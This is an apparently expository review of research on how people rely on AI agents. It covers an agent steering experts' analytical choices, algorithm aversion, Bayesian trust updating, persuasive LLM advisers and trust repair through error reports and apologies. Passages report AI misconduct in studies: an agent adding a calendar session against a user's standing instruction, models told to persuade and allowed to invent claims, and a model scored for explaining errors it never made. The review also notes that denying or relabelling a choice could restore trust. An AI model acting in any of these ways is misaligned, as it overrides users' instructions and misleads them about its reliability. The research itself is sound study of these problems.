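The strongest evidence of how much an agent can influence such choices comes from a randomised trial with experts. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had, to analyse data with Claude Code. This coding agent is made by Anthropic, where Joren and Tamkin work and Herdağdelen was in the Fellows Program. They wanted to test the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make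 the important decisions themselves (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, 2026).

The participants evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They made four decisions about the analysis, then recommended either expanding the programme or ending it. Each decision had two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of measuring success by the crop per hectare or by the crop relative to operating costs. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured for each decision. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and participants didn't know that its preference was random.

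The experts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the other one. The result would be the same if the agent had settled 72% of the decisions and the experts had made the remaining 28% on their own.

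The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect, of 17 points (p = .069). But its preferences in the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory analysis suggests that the agent influenced the conclusion mainly through those earlier decisions. An explanation attached to the final recommendation would come too late to undo that influence, because the expert would be judging results the agent had already helped to shape.

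The usual measures of reliance can't show whether these experts relied on the agent too much, because neither option was wrong. Going along with a reasonable suggestion saves time, and some experts may have found the agent's arguments convincing. But the agent convinced people of opposite conclusions depending on a coin flip, so their decisions can't mainly have reflected their own expertise or values. If many analysts used an agent with the same built-in preferences, their studies could agree for that reason alone, and readers might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

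The participants knew they were making decisions. Afterwards they recalled most of them accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Pointing out a choice, as Sidecar does, may therefore not be enough to make someone decide for themselves. Asking for their opinion first may not be enough either. When participants had already taken a side, the agent's preference changed how often they switched by 53 points.

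In a judgement call, an explanation has no error to reveal, and a persuasive case for one option mostly makes people less likely to choose the other. It would be more useful for the agent to say that both options are defensible, give the case for each, and show how the choice affects the result. *Agentic Path Maps* offers some support for this, because people gave less weight to one result when they could see others. It didn't test what happens when the agent also argues for one of them, though some participants wanted that, including one who asked for the agent's recommendation alongside the alternatives. In the farming trial, the agent always had a preference and argued for it, so the trial can't show whether a recommendation without arguments would have had the same effect.

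An agent could withhold its recommendation until the user has compared the options, and keep a record of it. When the experts had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Readers of their reports could not have known how much it had contributed. A list of decisions like the one in Aporia could show which option the agent recommended, what the user thought beforehand and what they finally chose.

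## How do people change their reliance after they see an AI fail?

Some of an agent's mistakes get through however well it explains itself, and a user who discovers one has to decide how much to rely on the agent next time. In the best-known early experiments, people gave up on algorithms too easily after seeing them make mistakes. In studies of language models, people have more often reacted too little to mistakes.

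### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and forecast the class percentile of past students. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Some people first saw how 15 of the model's forecasts turned out, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, with a bonus of $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result.

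The model's forecasts were off by about 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by about 27, so participants would have earned $1.78 by choosing the model and $1.38 by choosing their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Seeing their own, worse results didn't make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

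The finding held in the three other studies that varied which results people saw. In two of them, people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the third, people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's results and the human results saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

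Lost confidence explains only part of this. In the first study, people who hadn't seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5 and in themselves at about 2.6. People who had seen the results rated both at about 2.6, yet most of them chose themselves over the model. Dietvorst and his co-authors suggest that most people choose a model only when they are more confident in it than in the human.

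Later work narrowed the finding. The 2015 studies offered an all-or-nothing choice, but Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. This is consistent with the 2015 studies, in which people also had more confidence in the model until they saw its results. In a more recent meta-analysis, Li found that people's reluctance to accept AI is small and decreasing.

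### How far should one error move an estimate?

Whether people overreact to an error depends on how much they ought to react. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives one answer. In the version that Biswas and colleagues use as a benchmark,

new estimate = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

where p₀ is the user's starting estimate of how often the AI is right, S is how many earlier cases that estimate is worth, c is the number of right outputs since then, and f is the number of wrong ones. A user who has barely used the agent has a small S, and one with years of experience has a large S.

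Suppose an agent makes one error in ten bookings. The table shows what a traveller should then believe.

| Starting estimate | Worth 2 earlier cases | Worth 10 earlier cases | Worth 50 earlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 56.7% |
| 80% | 88.3% | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| 95% | 90.8% | 92.5% | 94.2% |

Travellers who expected more than one error in ten bookings should raise their estimate of the agent's accuracy after seeing only one. Only the traveller who started at 95% should lower theirs. The final estimate is 8.3, 5.0 or 1.7 points lower, depending on S, than it would be after ten correct bookings.

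The order of the bookings doesn't change the final estimate, but an early failure can make the traveller stop before reaching it. If a traveller starts with an estimate of 80%, given the weight of ten cases, and the first booking goes wrong, they should lower their estimate to 73%. If they then stop using the agent, they never see the nine correct bookings that would have raised it to 85%. At 73%, they should still keep using the agent if they would do worse without it and its errors are no more serious than their own.

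The formula suggests a more charitable explanation for part of algorithm aversion. People have a lifetime of experience with their own judgement, so S is large and 15 more results hardly matter. The model was new to them, so the same number of results should change their view of it more. In the study where the human forecaster was a stranger, seeing that person's results significantly lowered confidence in that person, as this explanation predicts, though confidence in the model fell more. But the explanation doesn't justify choosing the worse forecaster after seeing that it was worse.

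The formula also treats all errors as equally informative. If a booking agent fails only on airlines with unusual websites, those failures shouldn't reduce the traveller's confidence in it for other airlines.

### What people would pay for an imperfect tool

The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues lets us compare people's reactions with a standard. Its 577 participants watched the AI tool make ten attempts, guessed each time whether it would succeed, and saw a summary of the results. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where a success paid $0.50. Someone who cares only about average winnings should bid $0.50 times the chance of success, so a bid implies an estimate of that chance.

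| Failures in ten attempts | Bid that matches the tool's record | Average bid | Chance of success implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | 42% |

More failures lowered the bids by a small but statistically significant amount. The success rate fell by 40 percentage points from the best tool to the worst, while the chance of success implied by the bids fell by only 12. Judging by the tools' records, people bid far too little for the best one and nearly the right amount for the worst.

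Participants had good reasons to bid less than the tool's record would justify. They had to write its instructions themselves and may have doubted that they could, and some people dislike gambling. But these reasons probably don't explain why the bids varied so little. Even if people expected to write adequate instructions only 60% of the time, the chance implied by their bids should have fallen by 24 points. In the formula, the bids match a starting estimate of about 39%, given the weight of about 23 earlier cases. On that reading, people had modest expectations of the tool and ten demonstrations didn't change them much. The experiment had no group that saw ten successes, so it can't show whether the first failure lowered bids more than later ones.

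Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool got wrong. For half of the participants, it failed on the simplest ones, such as three boxes in a row, and for the other half it failed on the most complex. The researchers expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more, because a tool that fails where a person wouldn't is harder to predict. People bid an average of $0.23 for the AI after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But their ratings of how much AI helps them fell more after easy failures (p = .036).

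### Changing an estimate and acting on it

After a failure, a user's reliance can stay the same for several reasons. Suppose an agent books the wrong date and the traveller still lets it book the next trip. The traveller may think the agent is as reliable as before, slightly less reliable, or much less reliable. Biswas and colleagues argue in *The Belief Update Gate* that researchers should separate these cases because they call for different remedies. A running record of the agent's results might help a user who hasn't changed their estimate of its reliability, but would do little for one who already knows the agent is unreliable and uses it anyway.

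Their data come from an experiment reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). The 240 participants did ten trials each of checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. A simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. In each trial, participants chose whether to delegate to the AI, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

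Before each task, people also said what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. The researchers calculated S from these answers, so the benchmark reflected each person's own view of how much one result should matter. People's estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark. Suppose someone starts at 80% and gives that belief the weight of ten cases. Seeing the AI get three out of ten answers right on the grammar task should lower their estimate to 55%. If they moved only half that far, their estimate would be 67.5%, still more than double the AI's true accuracy.

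The reanalysis showed that this average combines two patterns. About two thirds of the time, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they moved it about 95% as far as the benchmark. That 95% excludes trials where people should have changed their estimate but didn't, so it doesn't show that they learned almost perfectly whenever they paid attention. People were more likely to change their estimate the further it was from the result. Allowing for that distance, they also changed it somewhat more often after the AI failed than after it succeeded.

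Some people never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy in 30 trials, even though they were further off than everyone else. Their estimates ended up 29.5 points away from its actual accuracy on average, compared with 21.1 points for the others.

When people did change their estimates, they changed how often they delegated only slightly. According to the original analysis, a 10-point higher estimate raised the odds of delegating by about 17% to 20%. At that rate, someone with a 60% chance of delegating who lowers their estimate from 80% to 73% would still delegate about 57% of the time. People who were more confident in their own ability delegated less, even when they had the same opinion of the AI.

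People also carried their estimates from one task to the next. Those whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with estimates about 3 points higher. The researchers treat this as a mistake, because they think a rational user would start afresh with an unrelated task. That seems too strict, since good performance on one task is normally some evidence of competence at another, although it was misleading in this experiment. For agents that do many kinds of work, the risk is that a user who has seen an agent write a hundred good emails will start out trusting it too much with payments.

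### Five conversations with an adviser

In these experiments, the AI could only give an answer. A language model can also argue for its answer, and Jones and colleagues tested whether people still learn from its mistakes when it does. In each of their four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated how sure they were. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

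The researchers told the model which answer to defend. Over the first four conversations, it was right every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the person's own answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed. Some people were shown the correct answer after each conversation (outcome feedback). The table shows how many people adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

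| Experiment | Fifth question | Outcome feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | One they were sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | One they were sure about and had right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
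| 4 (140 adults) | One they were sure about, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

When people got feedback, they followed a model with a good record more than one with a bad record, but without feedback the record made no significant difference. The third experiment is the best evidence for this because it assigned feedback at random, whereas the first two ran at different times. Without feedback, people followed the always-wrong model more (48% against 38%), but that difference could be due to chance.

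In the third experiment the model's fifth answer was always wrong, so the gap between 67% and 21% doesn't show that people's reliance was well calibrated. People started out 95% sure of the right answer on average, yet two thirds of those who had seen the model succeed four times switched to its wrong answer. Feedback lowered acceptance of the wrong answer from 48% to 21% after a bad record and raised it from 38% to 67% after a good one, so the two effects nearly cancel out. Feedback helps people tell good advisers from bad ones, but it can also make them more likely to accept a good adviser's first mistake, a risk for anyone who uses a mostly reliable agent.

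Four consecutive errors had a limited effect on people's reliance in the first experiment. When the always-wrong model disagreed with people, it persuaded 56% of them in the first conversation, 35% in the fourth and 61% in the fifth. People felt only 21% sure of their answers to the fifth question, compared with an average of 91% for the earlier ones. The errors seem to have made people more sceptical of the model when they already had a firm view, but many still followed it when they didn't. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have changed such an uncertain answer by chance, so the model still influenced people.

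Following the adviser after four errors wasn't necessarily unreasonable. If someone starts out believing the adviser is right 80% of the time, and gives that estimate the weight of ten cases, four errors should lower it to 57%, which is still better than the participants' own accuracy of about 50% on these questions. If they give it the weight of only two cases, it should fall to 27%, and they should pick whichever answer the adviser argues against. But participants' ratings suggest that their estimates were low. After the fifth conversation, they rated their willingness to follow the always-wrong model's advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, though most of them had just followed it. They seem not to have acted on what they believed, although they had seen one more result when they gave the ratings than when they chose their answers.

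Reliance on the language model generally started high and fell when people saw it fail. In the fourth experiment, people sided with the model in 83% of its first disagreements, before they knew anything about its accuracy. After four right answers, they sided with it 90% of the time, which wasn't a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that experience lowers people's trust in language models more than it raises it. A good record may still help somewhat. The model was right more often in the first conversations than in the last, which made the early rate look higher. A fairer comparison shows a rise from 74% to 90% (p = .041), but the researchers made it only after seeing the data.

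The fourth experiment also adds to the earlier findings on algorithm aversion, because another 123 people discussed the questions with a human participant instead of the model. People weren't told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the model recognised it as an AI. When the adviser was right only half the time, the model's success at persuading people fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last, while the human advisers' success hardly changed, from 50% to 45%. As in the 2015 studies, errors reduced the machine's influence more than the person's. But the model started so far ahead that after two errors in four it was still about as persuasive as a human who had been right every time (51%). The human advisers also wrote much shorter messages and often explained correct answers badly, so their arguments weren't as good as the model's.

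The model's arguments made students much more likely to adopt its wrong answer. In the third experiment, another 217 students saw only a one-line message naming the model's answer. In the last round, 17% of them adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42% of the students who had a conversation with the model. When students got feedback, the model's past accuracy affected how often both groups adopted its answer, and a one-line message from a model that had always been wrong persuaded only 6%.

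People without feedback still resisted some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But the students who had resisted its false claims didn't become more sceptical of the model itself. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable. An agent's users could easily do the same. If they notice a mistaken booking at all, they might correct it without checking the next one more carefully.

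The persuasion rates probably don't carry over directly to everyday use. Jones and colleagues instructed the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to make things up, whereas an ordinary assistant's errors are mostly unintentional. The first three experiments used students at one American university, and nobody earned more for a correct answer. The fourth used adults recruited online, but all of them got feedback, so the finding that people don't learn without feedback comes from the student experiments. Five short conversations in one session also can't show what people learn over months. The feedback was always immediate and authoritative, while a traveller may learn weeks later that a hotel was a poor choice and not know whether to blame the agent.

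### When an agent ignores an instruction

An agent can also fail by doing good work that the user didn't authorise. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, a paper on agents that start work without being asked. They had 30 students and professionals read scenarios that included four week-long records of an agent's behaviour. Participants rated their trust in the agent on a five-point scale after days 2, 4 and 7.

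In one scenario, a user taking a language class tells the agent to ask before adding any review session to the calendar. The agent does so on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session and a reminder without asking and tells the user afterward. The session is useful and doesn't clash with anything.

Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when the agent went from respecting the user's wishes to overstepping them, and rose by 1.27 points when it went back to respecting them. When the agent behaved well, overstepped once and then behaved well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the last action as appropriate (4.71). One participant said it takes a long run of good behaviour to make up for a single mistake.

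This looks like a much stronger reaction than the small changes in the other experiments, but it may be just as reasonable. Even a good forecaster makes wrong forecasts, so one error is weak evidence of a bad forecaster, whereas an agent that respects instructions should almost never ignore one. As a made-up example, suppose careful agents follow a standing instruction 99% of the time and careless ones 70%, and the user is 90% sure that theirs is careful. One violation is 30 times as likely from a careless agent, so the user should now be only 23% sure. Each time the agent then follows the instruction, the user should become only slightly more confident, because careless agents usually follow it too. The agent would have to follow it ten times in a row to bring the user back to 90%. Trust can therefore be slow to recover even when the user is weighing the evidence correctly.

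The study measured how much 30 people trusted an agent they had only read about, so it can't show whether they would have stopped using it. Users of a real agent also have more options than the people who had to choose between their own forecasts and a model's. Oh and colleagues give the example of a developer who lets an agent edit test code freely but starts reviewing the edits after repeated errors. The developer still delegates as much work as before, so a study that counted only how often people use the agent wouldn't detect the change.

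## What should an agent say when something goes wrong?

Users can rarely tell from one failure whether it was an accident or the first of many. The agent may have information that would help, such as a log of the step that went wrong. It can include this in an error report if it detects the mistake and discloses it.

### The parts of an error report

Suppose the Lisbon traveller forwards an invitation that gives the date of the meeting as 03/06. The agent reads this as March 6 and books a flight and a hotel, but the meeting is on June 3. When the agent discovers the mistake, it could send a vague report:

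> Sorry, there was a problem with your Lisbon booking. I've made some changes, so please check your itinerary.

Or it could send a clear one:

> I booked your Lisbon flight and hotel for March, but the meeting is on June 3. I misread 03/06 in the invitation as March 6. I've moved the hotel to June at no extra cost. The flight isn't refundable, but the airline will change it for $90 if you approve by midnight. I could make the same mistake with any date written this way, and I haven't checked the Madrid trip I booked last week.

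The clear report has six parts, each of which lets the traveller do something different.

| Part | In the clear report | What the traveller can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | The trip is in March instead of June | Judge how serious the problem is |
| Why | The agent misread 03/06 | Tell the agent which date format their colleagues use |
| What was affected | The flight and the hotel | Leave other arrangements alone |
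| What has been undone | The hotel is now in June | Avoid changing it a second time |
| What the user must do | Approve a $90 change by midnight | Keep the rest of the fare |
| Whether it is likely to recur | Yes, with any date in this format | Check the Madrid trip and similar bookings |

With the vague report, the traveller has to compare the whole itinerary with the original request. They might notice that the flight is in March and the hotel in June, and wrongly change the hotel. They could also miss the midnight deadline. The clear report would be better if it put that deadline first, because it is the only part that can't wait.

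The agent can check what it booked and cancelled against the airline's and hotel's confirmations, but it often has to guess why the error happened and therefore how likely it is to happen again. A language model can write a convincing explanation of an error whether or not it has found the real cause.

Designers can easily reward such guesses by accident. In *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, Hill, Owen and Hough (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 four everyday tasks and answered each reply with "I don't think that is right. Please try again", whether or not the reply contained a mistake. AI evaluators gave the model's second attempts 20% of the available marks for explaining the error, and 60% when the model had instructions on how to recover from errors. The test was tiny and had no human participants, but it shows how a model scored this way could earn marks by explaining an error it hadn't made.

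### What people learn from the stated cause

In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested how much it helps to know why a robot failed. They showed 186 people videos of a robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a caddy, a tray for a kit of gearbox parts. In every video the robot failed, either because the screw bin was empty, because someone had moved the bin, or because the caddy was out of reach.

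Each person watched three videos, each with a different failure and a different kind of message. In one, the robot said that it couldn't complete its task, but not why. In another, it explained the failure afterward, for example by saying that it couldn't pick up the screw because it couldn't detect it. In the third, it noticed in advance that one of its assumptions was false and warned that this would stop it from doing the next part of the task.

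| | No reason | Explained after failing | Warned beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Identified the cause: bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Identified the cause: bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Identified the cause: caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Confidence about the cause (out of 7) | 5.21 | 5.72 | 6.00 |
| Message came at an appropriate time (out of 7) | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |

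All the differences in trust were significant, and 127 of the 186 people preferred the robot that warned them. LeMasurier and colleagues recommend that robots detect and explain problems before failing.

But the experiment doesn't show that the earlier timing helped, because the warnings also contained more information. They gave the cause, such as the caddy being too far away, whereas the later messages gave only the action that had failed. People answered the questions after the video ended, so a later message that gave the cause would probably have helped them identify it about as well. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed one robot that gave the cause after failing and another that warned of a failure without giving the cause.

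Even the ratings of timing partly reflect what the robot said. People rated the timing of the robot that explained after failing as significantly more appropriate than that of the robot that gave no reason, though both spoke at the same point. Speaking early was also a sign of competence, as in the driving simulator, so the robot that gave warnings may deserve some of the extra trust.

The most useful result for designers is that the later explanations, which reported what had failed, could make people more confident in the wrong cause. When the bin was empty and the robot said it couldn't detect the screw, 52% of people concluded that the bin held screws the robot couldn't see, compared with 5% when the robot gave no reason. A worker who believed this might move things out of the camera's way instead of refilling the bin. Averaged over the three failures, people given these explanations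 identified the cause 45% of the time, compared with 39% for people given no reason, but they were significantly more confident.

LeMasurier and colleagues didn't measure reliance. Participants watched videos and never had to decide whether to help the robot, check its work or give it another task.

Researchers have since used language models to give earlier warnings. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot framework in which a language model lists the assumptions behind a request, and the robot checks them against its sensors and other data before it acts. The study tested whether the framework could identify false assumptions in ten everyday cases, but not how people responded. A travel agent could similarly compare 03/06 with the user's calendar before paying, which would make the error report unnecessary.

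### Explaining a refusal

An agent can also lose a user's trust without making a mistake, for example by putting off a request because something else is more urgent. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds because it was evacuating someone out of the players' sight. The robot told half of the players "I'm busy" and told the others that it had to help someone evacuate first.

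| Trust, out of 10 | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| With the reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason hardly softened the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely, and the difference at the end was significant (p = .026). A designer who measured trust only immediately after the refusal would have concluded the explanation was useless.

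A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, shows less benefit from explaining. Trust fell by 6.4 points when the agent said "I'm busy" and by 5.8 points when it gave the reason. These drops are almost the same size, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first was significant. The comparison also favours the explanation, because "I'm busy" is a curt thing to say to someone fighting a fire.

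The players were reasonable to trust the robot again, since it was pursuing the team's goals and came back to help. But they couldn't check its reason when they heard it, so a false one might have worked just as well. An agent that delays a booking to wait for a lower fare could include the fare and the time of its next check, which the user can verify.

### How chatbots apologise

Chatbots often apologise when a user points out a mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to compare three kinds of apology: a rote "I'm sorry", an explanatory apology that added a reason for the mistake, and an empathic one that acknowledged the harm to the user. Participants read conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, complained about a wrong reservation time, an invented citation, or career advice that relied on stereotypes about women. They chose between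 two apologies at a time. The correction that followed was always the same, and Alice was always satisfied with it.

| Error | Order of preference | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Invented citation | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |
| Stereotyped career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |

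Overall, people preferred explanatory apologies, and about half of the comments in favour of them mentioned the explanation. But in the career advice scenario, the chatbot explained that its assumption reflected stereotypes in its training data, and some people took this as an excuse. Some also found the empathic apologies patronising or insincere. Rote apologies were the least preferred in every scenario, though people who chose them usually liked that they were short.

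The explanations weren't equally informative. For the reservation, the chatbot said that it hadn't accounted for the time difference, so Alice would know what to check next time. For the citation, it said that it generates text from patterns in its training data without verifying it. That also applies to the replacement citation, so if Alice took the explanation seriously, she would have to check that one too. Perhaps this is why the explanation was less popular for the citation, although Ashktorab and colleagues didn't test that.

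People also rated whether they would trust the chatbot to be right next time. They were significantly more willing to trust it after the wrong reservation time than after the invented citation or the stereotyped advice. This makes sense if a wrong time zone is a slip and an invented source suggests a general weakness.

The study measured which apology people preferred, not whether it changed what they did next. Alice also found every error herself. An apology can leave out most of an error report if the user has already spotted the problem, but a traveller who doesn't know that the flight is in March needs the facts more than sympathy.

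### Repeated errors and broken promises

Researchers usually study robots' apologies as a form of trust repair, an attempt to restore trust after an error. The four standard strategies are to apologise, explain, promise to do better, and deny responsibility. Their results vary widely. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) reviews earlier work and counts three studies in which a robot's apologies repaired trust and three in which they didn't.

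A later meta-analysis by the same researchers covered 22 studies and 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood considers it too small to matter in practice, according to *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025).

Trust is harder to repair when a robot keeps failing. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and followed each with one of the four strategies: an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. People rated the robot's ability, benevolence (whether it means well) and integrity (whether it keeps to acceptable principles). No strategy fully restored the ratings of its ability, integrity or overall trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises restored its perceived benevolence about equally well, and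 denials did worst.

Webb and colleagues suggest that the next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover. But people may have been right not to regain trust in the robot's ability, since they had watched it fail repeatedly and an apology is no evidence that it has improved. An apology may be evidence of good intentions, if a robot can have them, which could explain why perceived benevolence recovered.

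A promise to do better makes a repeated error more damaging because the user can see that the robot broke it. *Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) reports an online study of a robot whose words repeatedly failed to match its gestures. People trusted the robot significantly less when it promised to do better and then failed again than when it had only apologised. An agent that promises never to misread a date again, but does not change how it reads dates, is therefore likely to lose more trust at its next mistake than if it had only apologised.

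*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) studied both what people do and what they report after a robot breaks a promise. 82 people played a shooting game against a robot that promised not to freeze their spaceship and then froze it. The robot either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button or celebrated. After the round, it either apologised or denied freezing the ship.

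Participants soon got the chance to freeze the robot in return. They were significantly more likely to do so when it had celebrated and then denied what it had done, even though freezing the robot earned people only 58 points on average, compared with 90 for the other option. But the robot was falsely denying something they had just seen, and revenge in a competitive game isn't the same as refusing to rely on an assistant.

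Sebo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with human job candidates, in which denying deliberate misconduct restored more trust than apologising for it. A designer who cared only about trust could conclude that an agent should sometimes deny what it did.

The effect of an explanation also depends on whether the agent made a mistake or a choice. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining an error repaired every aspect of perceived trustworthiness, while explaining a deliberate choice repaired only perceived ability. So if an agent chooses to add a calendar entry against the user's instructions, a good explanation may convince the user that the agent is competent, but not that it will follow their next instruction. Calling the choice an error might restore more trust, but it would mislead the user.

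Fixing or compensating for a mistake seems to help more than words. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), an online experiment with repeated violations, compensation was the most effective strategy for restoring trust and willingness to collaborate. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that people with a pessimistic attitude cared more about the robot correcting its mistake than expressing regret. Optimistic people tended to accept a single error and were largely indifferent to apologies. These findings support telling users what the agent has undone, ideally with a way to check, such as a link to the new confirmation after a hotel booking error.

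### When should a robot apologise?

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016) compared two times for a robot to apologise or make a promise. The robot led participants to a meeting room in a simulated office, taking some directly and the rest by a roundabout route. Then a fire alarm sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot towards an unmarked exit or find their own way, usually to a marked exit about as far away.

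When the robot gave no message, 71% of people followed it in the emergency if it had earlier taken the direct route, but only 24% did if it had taken a detour. An apology or promise right after the detour didn't raise that 24% significantly. The same kind of message during the emergency, when people were deciding whether to follow, raised it to about the level of the robot that had taken the direct route.

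Robinette and colleagues' messages worked when people were next deciding whether to trust the robot. These late messages came during the fire, after the detour was over, and the study didn't test messages during the mistake itself. Later summaries can obscure this timing. Webb and colleagues describe the comparison as repair "after" or "during" the violation, and cite it in support of explaining a refusal as it happens.

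The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one (p = .003), while the difference between the two apologies wasn't significant (p = .089). The promises also differed in wording. The early one was about "next time" and the late one about "this time". Robinette and colleagues suspect that a promise about a definite situation is more convincing.

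Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, repeated the experiment and varied other details.

| When the robot gave its message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| Right after the detour | 23% |
| In the emergency, for 3 seconds | 53% |
| In the emergency, for 5 seconds | 68% |
| In the emergency, for as long as the robot was in view | 70% |
| Right after the detour, no emergency | 42% |
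| When leaving the building, no emergency | 50% |

The late message again worked much better in an emergency. When there was no emergency, timing made no significant difference, so the result may not apply to someone calmly deciding whether to let an agent book another flight.

Both studies also excluded everyone who couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards. This removed 29% of the otherwise valid participants in the first study and 234 of 558 people in the second. The exclusions may have exaggerated the advantage of late messages. Someone who ran straight for the marked exit had little time to read the speech bubble above the robot, so people who ignored the robot may have been more likely to be excluded.

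Even if the advantage is real, it isn't clear that people should have followed the robot. They had seen it take a bad route, and its one-sentence promise gave them no evidence that it would do better. Robinette and colleagues also tested the message "This exit is closer", which worked even though the exit was about as far away as the marked one. The moment before a decision seems to be a good time to influence people, whether or not the message is true.

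The agent should report the error right away, because the traveller has to approve the flight change by midnight. The next time it makes a booking from an invitation, it could help the traveller check its work by mentioning that it misread a date last time and writing out the month it plans to book.

### Restoring trust that the agent deserves

Trust-repair experiments usually count a message as successful if trust goes back up. If the goal is calibrated reliance, the message succeeds only if the agent will be reliable enough to justify the restored trust. An agent can give the same apology whatever caused the error, so the apology can improve one user's judgement and make another's worse.

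Suppose an agent books the wrong date and then says, "I'm sorry about the wrong date. I've corrected it." The traveller doesn't know whether the airline's website was faulty for an hour and now works, or the agent misreads dates that put the day first and will keep doing so. The mistake lowers the traveller's estimate of the agent's accuracy to 85%, and the apology raises it to 95%.

Suppose also that checking a booking takes ten minutes of the traveller's time, worth $5, and finds 80% of errors, each of which would cost $100. If the traveller thinks the agent is 85% accurate, they check, because they expect checking to save an average of $12 per booking. If they think it is 95% accurate, they stop checking, because the expected saving falls to $4, less than the $5 their time is worth. These figures are invented.

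| | One-off fault | Recurring fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actual accuracy from now on | 98% | 75% |
| Traveller's estimate before the apology | 85% (13 points too low) | 85% (10 points too high) |
| Traveller's estimate after the apology | 95% (3 points too low) | 95% (20 points too high) |
| Effect of no longer checking, per booking | Saves $3.40 | Loses $15.00 |

The apology raises trust by ten points in both cases, so it would look equally successful in an experiment that measured only trust. After the one-off fault, the increase brings the traveller's trust closer to the agent's actual reliability. But after the recurring fault it makes the traveller's trust less accurate, and that traveller would have been better off without an apology.

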